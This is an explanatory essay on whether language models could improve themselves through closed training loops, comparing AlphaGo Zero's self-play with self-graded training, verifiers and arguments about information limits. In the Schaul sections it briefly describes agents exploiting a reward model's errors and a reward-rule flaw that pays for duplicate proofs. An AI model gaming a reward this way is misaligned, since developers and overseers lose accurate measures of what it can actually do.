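# Self-verification and self-generated training data as the key to recursive AI improvement

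## Self-play in games and the claim about language models

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which gains in an AI system increase its ability to produce further gains. On one account, improvement sustains itself once a model can reliably grade its own work and set its own exercises. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have relied on people for both. They learn first from text that people wrote, then from scores given to their answers by people or by programs that people wrote. Human text is finite, and human judgement is slow and expensive. A model that wrote its own problems and marked its own answers would need no more human text or judgement, and could keep learning for as long as someone paid for the computers.

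The account has a precedent in board games. In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that had never studied a human game. It trained by self-play, producing its own experience by playing against itself. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, called it arguably the strongest Go player in history. AlphaZero, which DeepMind previewed that December and published in full a year later, extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

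### How the game programs trained

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learn by reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a number (the reward) based on how well things turned out, and is adjusted to make well-rewarded actions more likely. In a board game, the reward comes at the end, as a win, a draw or a loss.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues built AlphaGo Zero around a single neural network. The network takes the stones on the board as input and outputs a list of probabilities, *p*, one for each possible move, and a single number, *v*, that estimates whether the player to move will win. Training starts from random settings, so both outputs are noise at first.

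Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations from the current position. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows a path through the tree, choosing at every position the move with the highest *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average of the evaluations so far beneath that move. *U* is a bonus that grows with the network's probability for the move and shrinks with the number of earlier visits, so the search also tries plausible moves it has visited less often. When the path reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the path. After the last simulation, the program converts the number of visits to each available move into a new list of probabilities, *π*. Silver and colleagues report that *π* usually picks out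 much stronger moves than the network's original probabilities, *p*.

The program then plays a move drawn from *π*, searches again for the other side, and carries on until the game ends. The rules of Go determine the winner of a game played to the end. To save computation the program also resigns games that its search rates as clearly lost, and the other side then wins. Either way the result *z* is +1 or −1. For every position in the game the program stores the position, the search's probabilities *π* and the result *z*. Training adjusts the network's parameters, *θ*, to reduce this quantity:

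*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − *π* · log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The term (*z* − *v*)² falls as the network's forecast *v* approaches the actual result *z*. The term −*π* · log *p* falls as the network's move probabilities *p* approach the probabilities *π* produced by the search. The term *c*‖*θ*‖² penalises large parameters to guard against overfitting. The adjusted network then guides the next round of searches. Because the network is better, these searches are stronger and supply better targets for the following round.

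AlphaGo Zero also tested each new network before using it to generate training data. After every 1,000 training steps, the system played 400 games between the new network and the best one so far, and replaced the best one only if the new one won more than 55% of them. The best network then generated the next 25,000 games. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used its latest network for self-play, and the method still worked.

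In its 3-day run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after months of training. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0. In a 40-day run with a larger network, it played 29 million games against itself and then beat AlphaGo Master 89 to 11. Master used the same algorithm but started from human games and hand-built features, and it had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

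Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to imitate strong human players. The imitator played better at the start and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but it lost to the self-taught player within the first 24 hours of that player's training. Learning from human data helped early on but apparently limited how strong the imitator could become.

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) reports that AlphaZero trained for about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. These times are a little misleading, because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips were generating games at the same time, and nine hours on 5,000 chips is about five years on one. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its games against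 Elmo, a champion shogi program, and 61% against the version of AlphaGo Zero from the 3-day run. The earlier preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), reports 44 million training games for chess and 24 million for shogi, with 800 simulations per move.

### What the games supplied

Four features of these games did much of the work, and the argument about language models turns on how many of them carry over.

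The most important is a perfect referee that takes almost no compute to run. AlphaGo Zero had the complete rules and used them to list the legal moves, work out the position after each move and score finished games. Even in Go, scoring took some care, because human conventions are not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries. DeepMind therefore trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring, which a program can apply to any final position, and kept Chinese rules for matches.

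Self-play also provides an opponent at the right level. Beginners and grandmasters learn little from playing each other, but a player's own copy is always an even match. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, who trained simulated bodies to compete in a 3D world, called this a natural curriculum because an environment full of equally skilled agents has the right difficulty at any skill level. OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota 2 went from barely matching a high-ranked player to beating top professionals in about a month. From this, OpenAI concluded in *More on Dota 2* (2017) that systems trained on a fixed dataset can only be as good as the dataset, whereas in self-play the data improves along with the player.

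Self-play also produces a large volume of games. The chess run generated well over a thousand a second, and a later Dota system from OpenAI played 180 years' worth of games against itself every day. Neither system needed a human opponent, a licence or a laboratory to produce them.

The last feature is a search that plays better than the network alone. Silver and colleagues measured this on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means a 75% chance of winning. The 40-day AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185 with search. The same network without search, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability, rated 3,055, slightly below the AlphaGo of 2015. This gap of 2,130 points kept the training going. If the search had chosen no better than the network, *π* would have equalled *p* on average, and the network would have learned nothing from it about which moves to choose.

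### The same loop with a language model

In the language-model version, the model proposes a task, attempts it (usually several times), grades the attempts, and trains on the result. Suppose the task is to write a program that finds the longest run of repeated letters in a text. The model writes out the problem, produces eight solutions, and scores each one. Training makes the higher-scoring solutions more likely, and then the model proposes another problem. Microsoft Research published a diagram of a five-step pipeline of this kind in 2023.

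Some terms make the loop easier to discuss. The generator is the model in its role of producing answers, proofs, code or plans. The verifier is whatever scores the generator's output. It may be a program with a fixed rule, a person, another model or the same model, and in the last case the model is self-grading. When training uses the verifier's score, that score is the reward. A closed loop is a training process that takes in no new data or judgements from outside once it has started. AlphaGo Zero's loop was closed in this sense. DeepMind installed the rules of Go before training began, and nobody added anything during the run. (Usage varies. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, keep "verifier" for evaluators with guarantees of soundness and call the rest judges.)

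Unlike AlphaGo Zero, a language model enters the loop already trained on human text, and it probably needs that training. *Planning in LLMs*, an essay comparing AlphaGo with language models, argues that starting from nothing would be extremely difficult because no human could rank the gibberish an untrained model produces. The loop for language models is therefore closed only after they have trained on a great deal of human writing.

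A language model mostly lacks the referee that a game provides. A program can fill that role for some work. A proof checker accepts or rejects a formal proof, and a test suite checks code by running it. Training against such programs, known as verifiable-reward training, is already common. But no program can settle whether an essay is good or a research question is worth asking. Those judgments need either a person, in which case the loop is no longer closed, or a model's opinion, which may be wrong.

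A wrong judgement does more harm when a language model grades itself than it did in Go. AlphaGo Zero also graded itself, in a way, since its network estimated the value *v* of each position, and early in training those estimates were worthless. But in games played to the end, the rules of Go determined the result *z*, and training moved *v* towards it. Resigned games did depend on the program's own assessment, so DeepMind turned off resignation in 10% of games and used those to keep the share of mistaken resignations below 5%. A language model whose own score is final has no such check, so a mistaken preference can persist or grow.

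The matched opponent does not carry over cleanly to language models either. A model that sets its own exercises has to get the difficulty right. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, the scores are identical and training cannot favor one attempt over another. Playing against a copy does not obviously fix this. In Go, a move that beats an equally strong player is good, at least against that player, but a problem that an equally strong model cannot solve may just be badly posed. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher known for his work on poker and the negotiation game Diplomacy, has said that self-play works for two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and is much harder to use elsewhere. The remark appears in *Self play and autocurricula in the age of agents*, a blog post by the investor Amplify Partners. The AlphaGo Zero paper likewise describes its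 approach as most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information.

A language model can easily produce large amounts of text, but a commenter on *Planning in LLMs* disputed that this is equivalent to self-play in games. The commenter asked of any such scheme, "where does improvement come from?" In Go, the simulator implicitly contains every possible game, and those games are all there is to Go, so using computation to play is the same as gathering data. A language model that thinks at length and then trains on its best conclusions learns to reach them faster, but gains no new facts about the world. The commenter expected that a student model trained only on another model's approval would find some peculiar gibberish that the other model scored highly, and learn almost nothing else.

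This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and it is stronger for some subjects than for others. Mathematics and programming resemble Go in that the consequences follow from the rules, and anyone with enough computation can work them out. The commenter seems to agree, and guessed that workable self-play for language models would look like a "Bayesian or mathematical 'game'". The argument is weaker for medicine or economic policy, because a model cannot learn how patients respond to a new drug, for example, through internal deliberation alone.

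Language models have a rough counterpart to search. A model can produce many answers and keep those that a verifier scores highest, which is a crude way to improve on its first attempt. How much this helps depends on the verifier. The generation–verification gap is the rise in average quality from filtering a model's outputs by a verifier's scores, and it corresponds to the 2,130 Elo points that search added in Go. If a model cannot distinguish its good answers from its bad ones, the gap is zero and the loop cannot improve the model.

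In practice, few language-model systems run without people. Chen and colleagues found that nearly all the work in their survey improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator while humans audit the outcome. Little of it fell into their closed-loop category, in which a system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review.

### What "self-sustaining" means

Improvement is self-sustaining when each round leaves the system at least as able to make the next gain, without new human data or judgement. The system can use human text from before the loop started or a checker that someone wrote in advance, but it cannot rely on people for new problem sets or ratings in every round. Electricity and chips are outside the definition.

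A rising score is not enough to meet the standard, because a model can improve for three rounds on its own output and then stop once it has learned all it can from it. The standard does not require acceleration, so a process that made equal gains indefinitely would meet it. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, distinguish recursive improvement from repeated optimisation on similar grounds. They conclude that existing studies do not yet establish "unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement".

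AlphaGo Zero met the standard within Go while it still had room to improve. Each round's stronger network produced stronger searches without human intervention, although DeepMind did re-tune the search settings between the 3-day and 40-day runs, using the network from the shorter run. The system got better at Go, but its learning algorithm stayed as DeepMind wrote it, and the gains did not transfer to other games. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, and according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

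The claim about language models is more ambitious. One model proposes the tasks, attempts them and grades the attempts, so progress in one role might carry over to the others. A model that got better at programming might also get better at the programming needed to build its successor. AlphaGo Zero offers no evidence on whether this would happen, because the rules of Go scored its games perfectly from the start and its grading never had to improve.

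## The case that a closed loop is enough

Those who think a language model could improve the way AlphaGo Zero did usually name conditions under which a closed loop would work, and argue that developers could meet them. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024), a position paper by a Google DeepMind researcher, makes the most general version of this argument.

Schaul starts from a tipping point on the way to superhuman AI, when the system itself replaces human data, labels and preferences as the main driver of its improvement. Human sources, he writes, "can only scale so far". He studies the extreme case, a system that takes in nothing from the world, because it is the clearest, though he concedes that it is not the most practical.

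### Three conditions

Schaul describes a closed system containing an agent that changes over time. An outside observer measures the agent's performance, but the measurement cannot feed back into the system. The agent therefore has to learn from substitutes inside the system, such as a reward function or a critic (anything that scores outputs). The process counts as self-improvement if the agent's outputs affect what it later learns from and the observer sees its performance rise. Schaul calls the process recursive when the outputs can become inputs, and Socratic learning when both are also language. The name refers to Socrates, who sought knowledge by questioning people rather than by collecting observations.

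He argues that such an agent can master any ability if its feedback is informative and aligned, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough computing power and memory.

Informative feedback is frequent, clean and early enough to learn from. Aligned feedback ranks outputs as the observer would, and continues to do so as the agent changes. Schaul points out that reinforcement learning's reputed ability to correct itself applies to behaviour given the feedback, not to the feedback itself. Designers therefore have to get the critic right before they close the system, and a small flaw in it may become exploitable only much later.

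The agent also generates its own data, so it has to keep producing varied material across everything the observer cares about. Good feedback does not guarantee this, because a critic might rank a better proof above a worse one every time and the agent might still never write the better one.

Schaul mostly sets scale aside. Researchers have repeatedly solved hard problems with reinforcement learning by giving fairly simple algorithms enough experience and compute, and compute keeps growing. In his view, if feedback and coverage are good enough, only time and resources limit how far the agent can go.

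His example is a closed system that looks for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers. The system contains an agent that reads and writes mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and a second collection, initially empty, for lemmas (intermediate results used to prove other statements). The agent earns one point for each new verified proof of a statement in the first collection, and it can add new statements of its own to the second. Over time it may learn to break theorems into parts and write lemmas that are useful in many proofs, and so prove a growing share of the first collection. Eventually the verified proofs include one of the Riemann hypothesis, and the observer, who is interested only in that result, stops the system.

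The example shows that the idea of a closed system discovering something nobody knew is coherent, but not that such a system would do so. As defined, the reward also goes to a second, slightly different proof of a theorem the agent has already proved, and agents tend to find flaws like this during long training. Mathematics is also a favourable case, as Schaul says in a footnote, because a proof checker removes most of the feedback problem.

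Outside mathematics, he argued, no training method used for language models in 2024 had feedback good enough for Socratic learning. Next-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict how existing text continues, is based on real data, but it matches poorly what people want from models and cannot go beyond the text. Human preferences match what people want by definition, but collecting them requires input from outside the system. Developers can instead train a reward model to imitate those preferences and put it inside the system, but the agent can then exploit the reward model's errors, and the reward model is least reliable on outputs unlike those that people rated. He says firmer measures exist, but often only for narrow tasks, which presumably include those where models train against automatic checkers.

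### Many narrow games

Schaul proposes to get around this with language games, a term borrowed from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Schaul defines a language game as a set of rules that a programmer could write as code, under which one or more players read and write language and each receives a numerical score at the end. Debate and negotiation both fit this definition. In a negotiation game, two copies of a model might divide a pile of goods worth different amounts to each, and each would score the total worth of its share. Such a game produces new data for as long as anyone plays it, and every round ends with feedback.

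A single game that taught everything would need a scoring rule for everything, which is very hard to get right. Schaul therefore proposes many narrow games, each with a score that somebody can define reliably, and a "meta-critic" that decides which ones the agent should play. The meta-critic judges whether a game helped the agent on balance, rather than judging individual answers, and it can wait until the agent has played for a while. Schaul thinks this is a much more forgiving job, since noticing that a game has taught bad habits may be far easier than designing a game that never could. Because games are code, the agent might also learn to write its own, first by varying existing games and later from scratch.

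The main question about this proposal is whether it solves the feedback problem or moves it up a level. The meta-critic still needs some idea of what the observer wants. Schaul suggests that a validation set, a sample of tasks like those the observer cares about, could guide the choice of games. This would build in human judgement at the start, which the definition of a closed loop allows, but a fixed set of tasks becomes less informative as the agent outgrows it. Schaul concedes that an agent that both invents its games and chooses among them has no well-defined feedback at that upper level. He calls it an open research question whether a stand-in such as learning progress would be enough. He also expects people building a real system of this kind to keep checking it and stepping in, so "boundless" describes what is possible in principle rather than a plan.

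### Solved problems as training data

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made a more practical version of the case in January 2025, in a long comment on OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Gwern argued that such a model is useful largely as a source of training data for the next one, and less as a product to release (quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog, 2025). An o1 session may go through many dead ends before it arrives at the right answer. A developer can cut the dead ends and train the successor on the clean transcript, so that it reaches the answer more directly. Given the same long thinking time, the successor then solves problems that o1 could not solve, and those transcripts become training data for the model after that.

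The argument relies on two properties of search, meaning any method that uses extra computation on a single problem. The first is that search lets a model perform like a much larger one. Gwern cites an estimate by Noam Brown of OpenAI that even a fairly short search, if effective, can match a model hundreds or thousands of times bigger. Transcripts from a model with search are therefore a sample of what a far more advanced model would write, before anyone can build that model.

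The other property is that the gains from search soon level off. Gwern remarks that if search alone were enough, programs would have solved chess in the 1960s. A computer can easily examine more positions than a grandmaster, but it needs better judgement to choose the right ones.

Search and training have to alternate because search finds the training data and training makes the next search worthwhile. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a model solves a certain problem once in a million attempts, and a checker can recognise a correct solution. A thousand attempts have about a 0.1% chance of success, and raising that chance tenfold by making more attempts costs ten times as much. If training on the easier problems it has already solved raises the model's success rate on this one to once in a thousand, the same thousand attempts have about a 63% chance of success.

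Gwern's evidence for the pattern is a set of board-game experiments by Jones (2021), *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style players on Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons and each tries to connect two opposite sides. He varied the board size and found that experiments on small boards, which need less compute, could predict results on large ones. With a fixed amount of compute, performance fell predictably as the board grew. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) summarises the result by saying that a player's Elo rating rose with the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of points, whatever the board size. Neumann and Gros found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

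Jones also measured how far training and search could replace each other. A player with ten times the training compute needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well. For any one trained network, strength rose with more search along an S-shaped curve and then levelled off. A better-trained or larger network levelled off at a higher strength. In a follow-up comment, Gwern added that each round of such a loop can train a new network of any size on the data from the last round, so the limit of one network need not be the limit of the process.

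Gwern was trying to explain why people at OpenAI sounded so optimistic, and he did not wholly believe the case he had made. He soon added that he did not think the company had reached human-level general intelligence or was about to. Until such training produced "real far transfer", skill in one subject that carries over to a distant one, it might turn out to be a trick that raises benchmark scores once, after which progress returns to its usual pace. Being very good at coding, he wrote, does not automatically make a model very good at booking plane tickets. Most subjects lack clear rules like Go's for judging success, and even in mathematics a checker can confirm that a theorem is true but not whether it is worth having. He also acknowledged that models sometimes begin to generalise quite suddenly once their training data is diverse enough, and that complete mastery of mathematics and programming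 would be an enormous change even if nothing else followed.

### Amplify, distil, repeat

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord describes the same loop under an older name, iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification means running a model with more computation so that it gives better answers, and distillation means training a model to give those answers without the extra computation.

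Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, where tree search did the amplifying and training the network on the search's choices did the distilling. He calls the starting network *M*₀ and its distilled successors *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on, up to *M*ₘₐₓ, which can no longer get meaningfully better at predicting its own amplified version. AlphaGo Zero reached this limit after its 40-day run, even though it had a perfect check on who won each game. By then, with search, it rated about 1,450 points above AlphaGo Lee and some 2,000 above the best human players.

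For a language model, *M*₀ would be something like GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already trained on a vast amount of text. Amplifying it means letting it reason at length through many calls to itself, as o1 does. Distilling means training *M*₁ to produce the final answer without the long working. Ord thinks that repeating this could in principle improve a model a great deal, and that each round might take much less time than training a new model on text. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, such a system could credibly improve its own general intelligence, which would be a form of recursive self-improvement.

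Ord is cautious about whether this would work. The process might plateau early, need rapidly growing networks to absorb each round, take too many steps or too long over each, or require years of engineering. It also needs a way to identify the better answers. Ord notes that extra computation helps most where a program can verify the solution, as in much of mathematics and programming. For writing, he suggests producing many essays, editing them over several rounds, and keeping only those that score well for originality, insight and lack of detectable errors. If another model does the scoring, the loop reinforces that model's preferences.

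Ord's October 2025 preprint, *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, used benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to compare the gains from more compute in reinforcement learning with the gains from more compute at the time of answering. Matching the gain from 100 times more compute at the time of answering typically took 10,000 times more compute in reinforcement learning. At the rate Jones found in Hex, about 50 times more training would have been enough. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Jones counted all the training of networks that began from nothing, while Ord counted only the reinforcement learning added to models already trained on text. Distilling finished transcripts into a successor may also take less compute than reinforcement learning. But the gap is a factor of 200, which suggests that language models need much more compute than game programs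 to turn search into lasting skill. Ord concluded that the impressive gains of the preceding year had come from starting at a very low base, and that further increases on that scale would soon be impractical.

### Can a closed system learn anything new?

The loop also faces an objection of principle, which rests on a theorem called the data processing inequality. Suppose that *X* is the thing one wants to know about, *D* is some data that depends on *X*, and *Z* is anything computed from *D* without further access to *X*. The mutual information *I*(*X*;*D*) is the number of bits by which knowing *D* reduces one's uncertainty about *X*. The inequality states that

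*I*(*X*;*Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*D*)

Sharpening a blurred photograph of a number plate may make the plate easier to read, but it cannot recover a digit that left no trace in the photograph.

The proof is short. The information that *D* and *Z* jointly carry about *X* breaks down in two ways:

*I*(*X*;*D*) + *I*(*X*;*Z*|*D*) = *I*(*X*;*Z*) + *I*(*X*;*D*|*Z*)

The term *I*(*X*;*Z*|*D*) is the information *Z* adds about *X* once *D* is known. It is zero because *Z* is computed from *D* alone. Therefore *I*(*X*;*Z*) equals *I*(*X*;*D*) minus *I*(*X*;*D*|*Z*), which is never negative, so *I*(*X*;*Z*) is at most *I*(*X*;*D*). Randomness in the computation does not change this, because the random draws carry no information about *X*.

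Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply this to a model that trains on its own output. If *Z*ₜ is the model after round *t* and nothing else enters the loop, then *I*(*X*;*Z*ₜ₊₁) ≤ *I*(*X*;*Z*ₜ) in every round, so the information at best stays the same. In practice, small samples and imperfect training lose a little of it each time, so they regard model collapse, the decline of models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output, as what the theorem predicts. In their own work, they had a judge model infer the criteria for a good answer from the conversation, then repeatedly trained it on its own earlier judgements. Its acceptance rate fell every round until it rejected nearly everything, although the answers it was judging stayed the same.

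The standard reply is that AlphaZero did learn something. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that the rules of chess and the AlphaZero algorithm both have short descriptions, so by the classical measures the finished network contains almost no information beyond them. Yet the network takes up megabytes and plays better than any human. They trace this puzzle to the classical theory's assumption that the observer has unlimited computation. Such an observer could work out the best move in every position from the rules alone and would have nothing to learn, but a player with limited time does not know the best move until something has worked it out. The inequality still holds, but it rules out nothing here, because the limit it sets is complete knowledge of the game.

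*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes the same point with intercepted messages. An encrypted message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since someone with infinite computation could decrypt it, but the information is useless until somebody does. The paper's revised measure counts only the information that an observer with limited resources can extract. By that measure, decryption creates information, so the data processing inequality no longer holds.

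Finzi and colleagues prove a similar result for pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string that looks random. For a generator *G* that turns a seed *U*ₖ of *k* bits into *n* bits,

*H*(*G*(*U*ₖ)) − *H*(*U*ₖ) > *n* − *k* − *n*ε − *c*

Here *H* is the amount of randomness apparent to an observer with limited computing time, ε is that observer's small advantage in distinguishing the output from true randomness, and *c* is a constant. A long enough output therefore seems to contain far more information than the seed, even though a fixed program produced all of it.

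Data that only looks random is no use to a learner, so they also tested whether computation can produce structure that a model can learn. They used cellular automata, which are rows of on-or-off cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. They ran a rule for 48 steps on random rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the result from the starting row. Under rule 15, the models learned the pattern almost at once, and there was little to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress because the output was unpredictable to them. Under rule 54, they kept improving as the training compute grew. The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, so computation can evidently produce learnable structure from very little, but it can produce noise just as easily. Epiplexity, their measure of learnable structure,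 does not show whether that structure is useful for any particular task.

The essay *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, on Gwern's website, applies the reply to ordinary training. A developer can have the chess program Stockfish generate many games and train a language model on the transcripts. The model learns to play fairly well without any search. The transcripts contain no information beyond the rules of chess, so the model has absorbed Stockfish's computation. The essay treats best-of-*n* sampling the same way. A model writes *n* answers and trains on the best one, which teaches it to do in one attempt what used to take *n*.

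Li and colleagues do not deny that loops like these can work. In their terms a successful loop has an external signal *S*, such as a proof checker, a test suite or a judge that stays fixed while the model changes, and the bound becomes

*I*(*X*;*Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*D*) + *I*(*X*;*S*|*D*)

Schaul's Riemann system is open by this definition, because Lean's verdicts do not depend on the agent, but closed by his own, because nothing enters once it is running. Much of the apparent disagreement is therefore about what "closed" means. The real disagreement is about loops in which the model is the only judge of its own output. Li and colleagues expect these loops to degrade, but the theorem alone does not establish that, because mutual information and performance are different quantities. A model can have all the information it needs and still answer badly, and further computation might improve its answers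 even if its mutual information with the truth stays the same or falls slightly.

So the reply shows that a closed loop has room to improve, but not what would steer it toward improvement. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) point out in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that a successor trained only to reproduce its predecessor's outputs will be the same model again if the training works perfectly. If the training is imperfect, the successor will differ, and the difference may be useful, neutral or destructive. AlphaZero got its direction from the rules of the game, which determined who had won.

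### Facts that the data never implied

The reply covers only what follows from what the system already has, as in chess and most of mathematics. However long the system thinks, the data processing inequality still limits what it can learn about facts that the starting material leaves open, such as the result of an election held after training, the contents of a private archive, or the number of fish in an unsurveyed lake.

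Many facts fall between the two and are hard to classify. The melting point of a compound that no chemist has made probably follows from known physics, but calculating it may be harder than making the compound and heating it. Finzi and colleagues note that if a large enough computer could precisely simulate the processes behind natural data, synthetic data could replace all of it. Someone who believes in closed loops can take this as a reason to expect that computation can reach most useful facts, while a skeptic can reply that nobody has such a computer and that a simulation with a slightly wrong starting point will produce wrong answers that look certain. Demis Hassabis, who heads the laboratory that built AlphaZero, told Axios in January 2026 that the real world is "way messier, way more complicated than the game" (*Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*).

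Schaul's own conditions imply the same limit. He asks the reader to imagine what knowledge a circle of philosophers would have produced after deliberating for thousands of years. They might have a great deal of mathematics, but they would not know how many fish were in a particular lake, because their feedback could not distinguish a right answer from a wrong one. A critic inside a closed system can reward the right number only if the system started with that number or with information from which it follows.

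## The case that the signal must come from outside

Schaul's philosophers could not count the fish in a lake by thinking. People who doubt that a closed loop is enough disagree about how much human work is like this. Some think a system can improve at anything that an outside check can score easily and often, a range that is already wide and grows whenever someone writes a new check. Others think that for most valuable skills, nobody knows how good an attempt was until it has had consequences in the world, and no check written beforehand can replace those consequences.

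### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei gave the first view its best-known form in July 2025. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei, 2025) starts from the fact that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost none to check. A team of engineers might need years to write the code behind Instagram, but anyone can open the site and see whether it works. Answering a question from the BrowseComp test may require visiting hundreds of websites, but a proposed answer is quick to confirm because the checker can search for it directly.

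Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as long to check as to do. Verifying every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a new diet (Wei's example is "Eat only bison and broccoli"), but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

Verifier's law holds that a task is easy to train AI on in proportion to how verifiable it is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei breaks verifiability into five properties:

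1. Objective truth: people agree on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: a checker can handle many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the score follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: the score ranks many solutions to one problem, rather than only passing or failing them.

One problem with all five properties is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side 1. Everyone agrees that smaller is better. A program can instantly confirm that the small hexagons do not overlap, check thousands of arrangements in parallel, and rank them by the side length of the outer hexagon. Google's AlphaEvolve works on such problems by proposing solutions, scoring them and building on the best. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem with these five properties within a few years. His main reason is that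 such problems let a developer make a very large number of highly informative training updates.

People can also make a task easier to check by preparing for it. A competition mathematics problem is trivial to mark with an answer key. Reading someone's code for errors is tedious, but a good set of test cases catches most of them in seconds. Preparation helps less with a request like "Name a Dutch soccer player", because even with a list of famous players, a checker would still have to look up anyone not on it.

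The evidence for the law is weaker than its name suggests. Wei notes that AI systems have solved most benchmarks, and that most of those are easy to verify. But he also says that hard-to-verify benchmarks are less likely to become popular, so the evidence includes few of them. The fifth property, a continuous score, also matters more than he allows. He suggests turning pass-or-fail results into a continuous score by averaging over many problems. This works for training on a thousand school exercises, but for a single unsolved problem the average stays at zero until the first success.

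A quick check can also miss part of the task. Someone trying out a copy of Instagram will notice if photos do not load, but not if the site stores passwords insecurely. Training a model on that person's verdict therefore does not teach it to store passwords securely.

The law also does not specify who does the preparation. If people have to write the answer keys and tests, improvement is limited by how much of that work they are willing to do. If a model can write good tests for tasks it cannot yet do, Wei's view is close to Schaul's.

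### Attempts have to be cheap too

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, thinks that easy checking is not enough. It is easy to check whether an agent clicking through a website ordered the right item, yet models have improved at this kind of computer use much more slowly than at coding, as Patel pointed out in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026). He attributes this partly to a shortage of good visual training data and partly to the task not being "grindable". To train a model at coding, a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project and have them all attempt the same missing feature. If the developer sent a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build replicas of sites like Gmail or Slack instead, but this is slow. Patel expects computer use to improve quickly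 once models can code the replicas themselves.

He sees no such remedy for building a business, winning a court case or helping a candidate win an election. An election has a clear result, so it meets Wei's first condition. But the result comes only once, after months, and nobody can rerun the campaign a thousand times with one speech changed to find out which decision mattered. Grindability depends on whether a task can be attempted many times, which Wei's conditions on the speed and scale of checking don't cover.

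Patel describes the AI companies' main research bet as a way around this. Training models on millions of verifiable tasks in thousands of environments may give them a general ability to make progress on unfamiliar problems, and they could then learn the rest of a job while doing it. He considers it an open empirical question whether this will work.

### Reed's argument

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance research centre GovAI, thinks the bet will fail outside coding and a few similar fields. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), he argues that even fully automating AI research would not quickly produce a system that outperforms people at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed warns that he makes bombastic claims, often flippantly, and calls one of his premises partly a guess.

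He begins by arguing that models seem to get good at what they have practised rather than gain one general ability, which would explain why their abilities are so uneven. He points to Mechanize, a company that builds training environments and describes each one as a week's work by an engineer to repair a single failure in a leading model. If reinforcement learning spread skill widely, he reasons, the companies would have demonstrated it by now. But he is inferring this from a lack of evidence. Companies might also buy narrow environments because they bring quick gains, whether or not the training builds broader skill.

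Reed then claims that most tasks have no material for a model to practise on. People have written descriptions, commentary and advice, but have not recorded the steps. Code is an exception because the text of a program is the work itself, and programmers have put enormous amounts of it online. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," Reed writes, referring to the code-sharing site and a start-up's second large funding round. Training a model on what people have written about such work is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He guesses that without the internet, AI coding would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most other work is in that position now. More efficient learning would not help, because even a model that needs a hundredth of the data cannot learn where there is none.

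His example of the card game Dominion works against him. Models write fluent strategy advice for the game, but he says training on such advice does not produce a good player. However, a programmer can code the game's rules, so a model could practise by playing against itself, with no record of human games. The premise holds only for tasks that nobody can simulate, and only if descriptions are nearly worthless as preparation. The second condition seems too strong, since people do get something from reading about negotiation before they negotiate.

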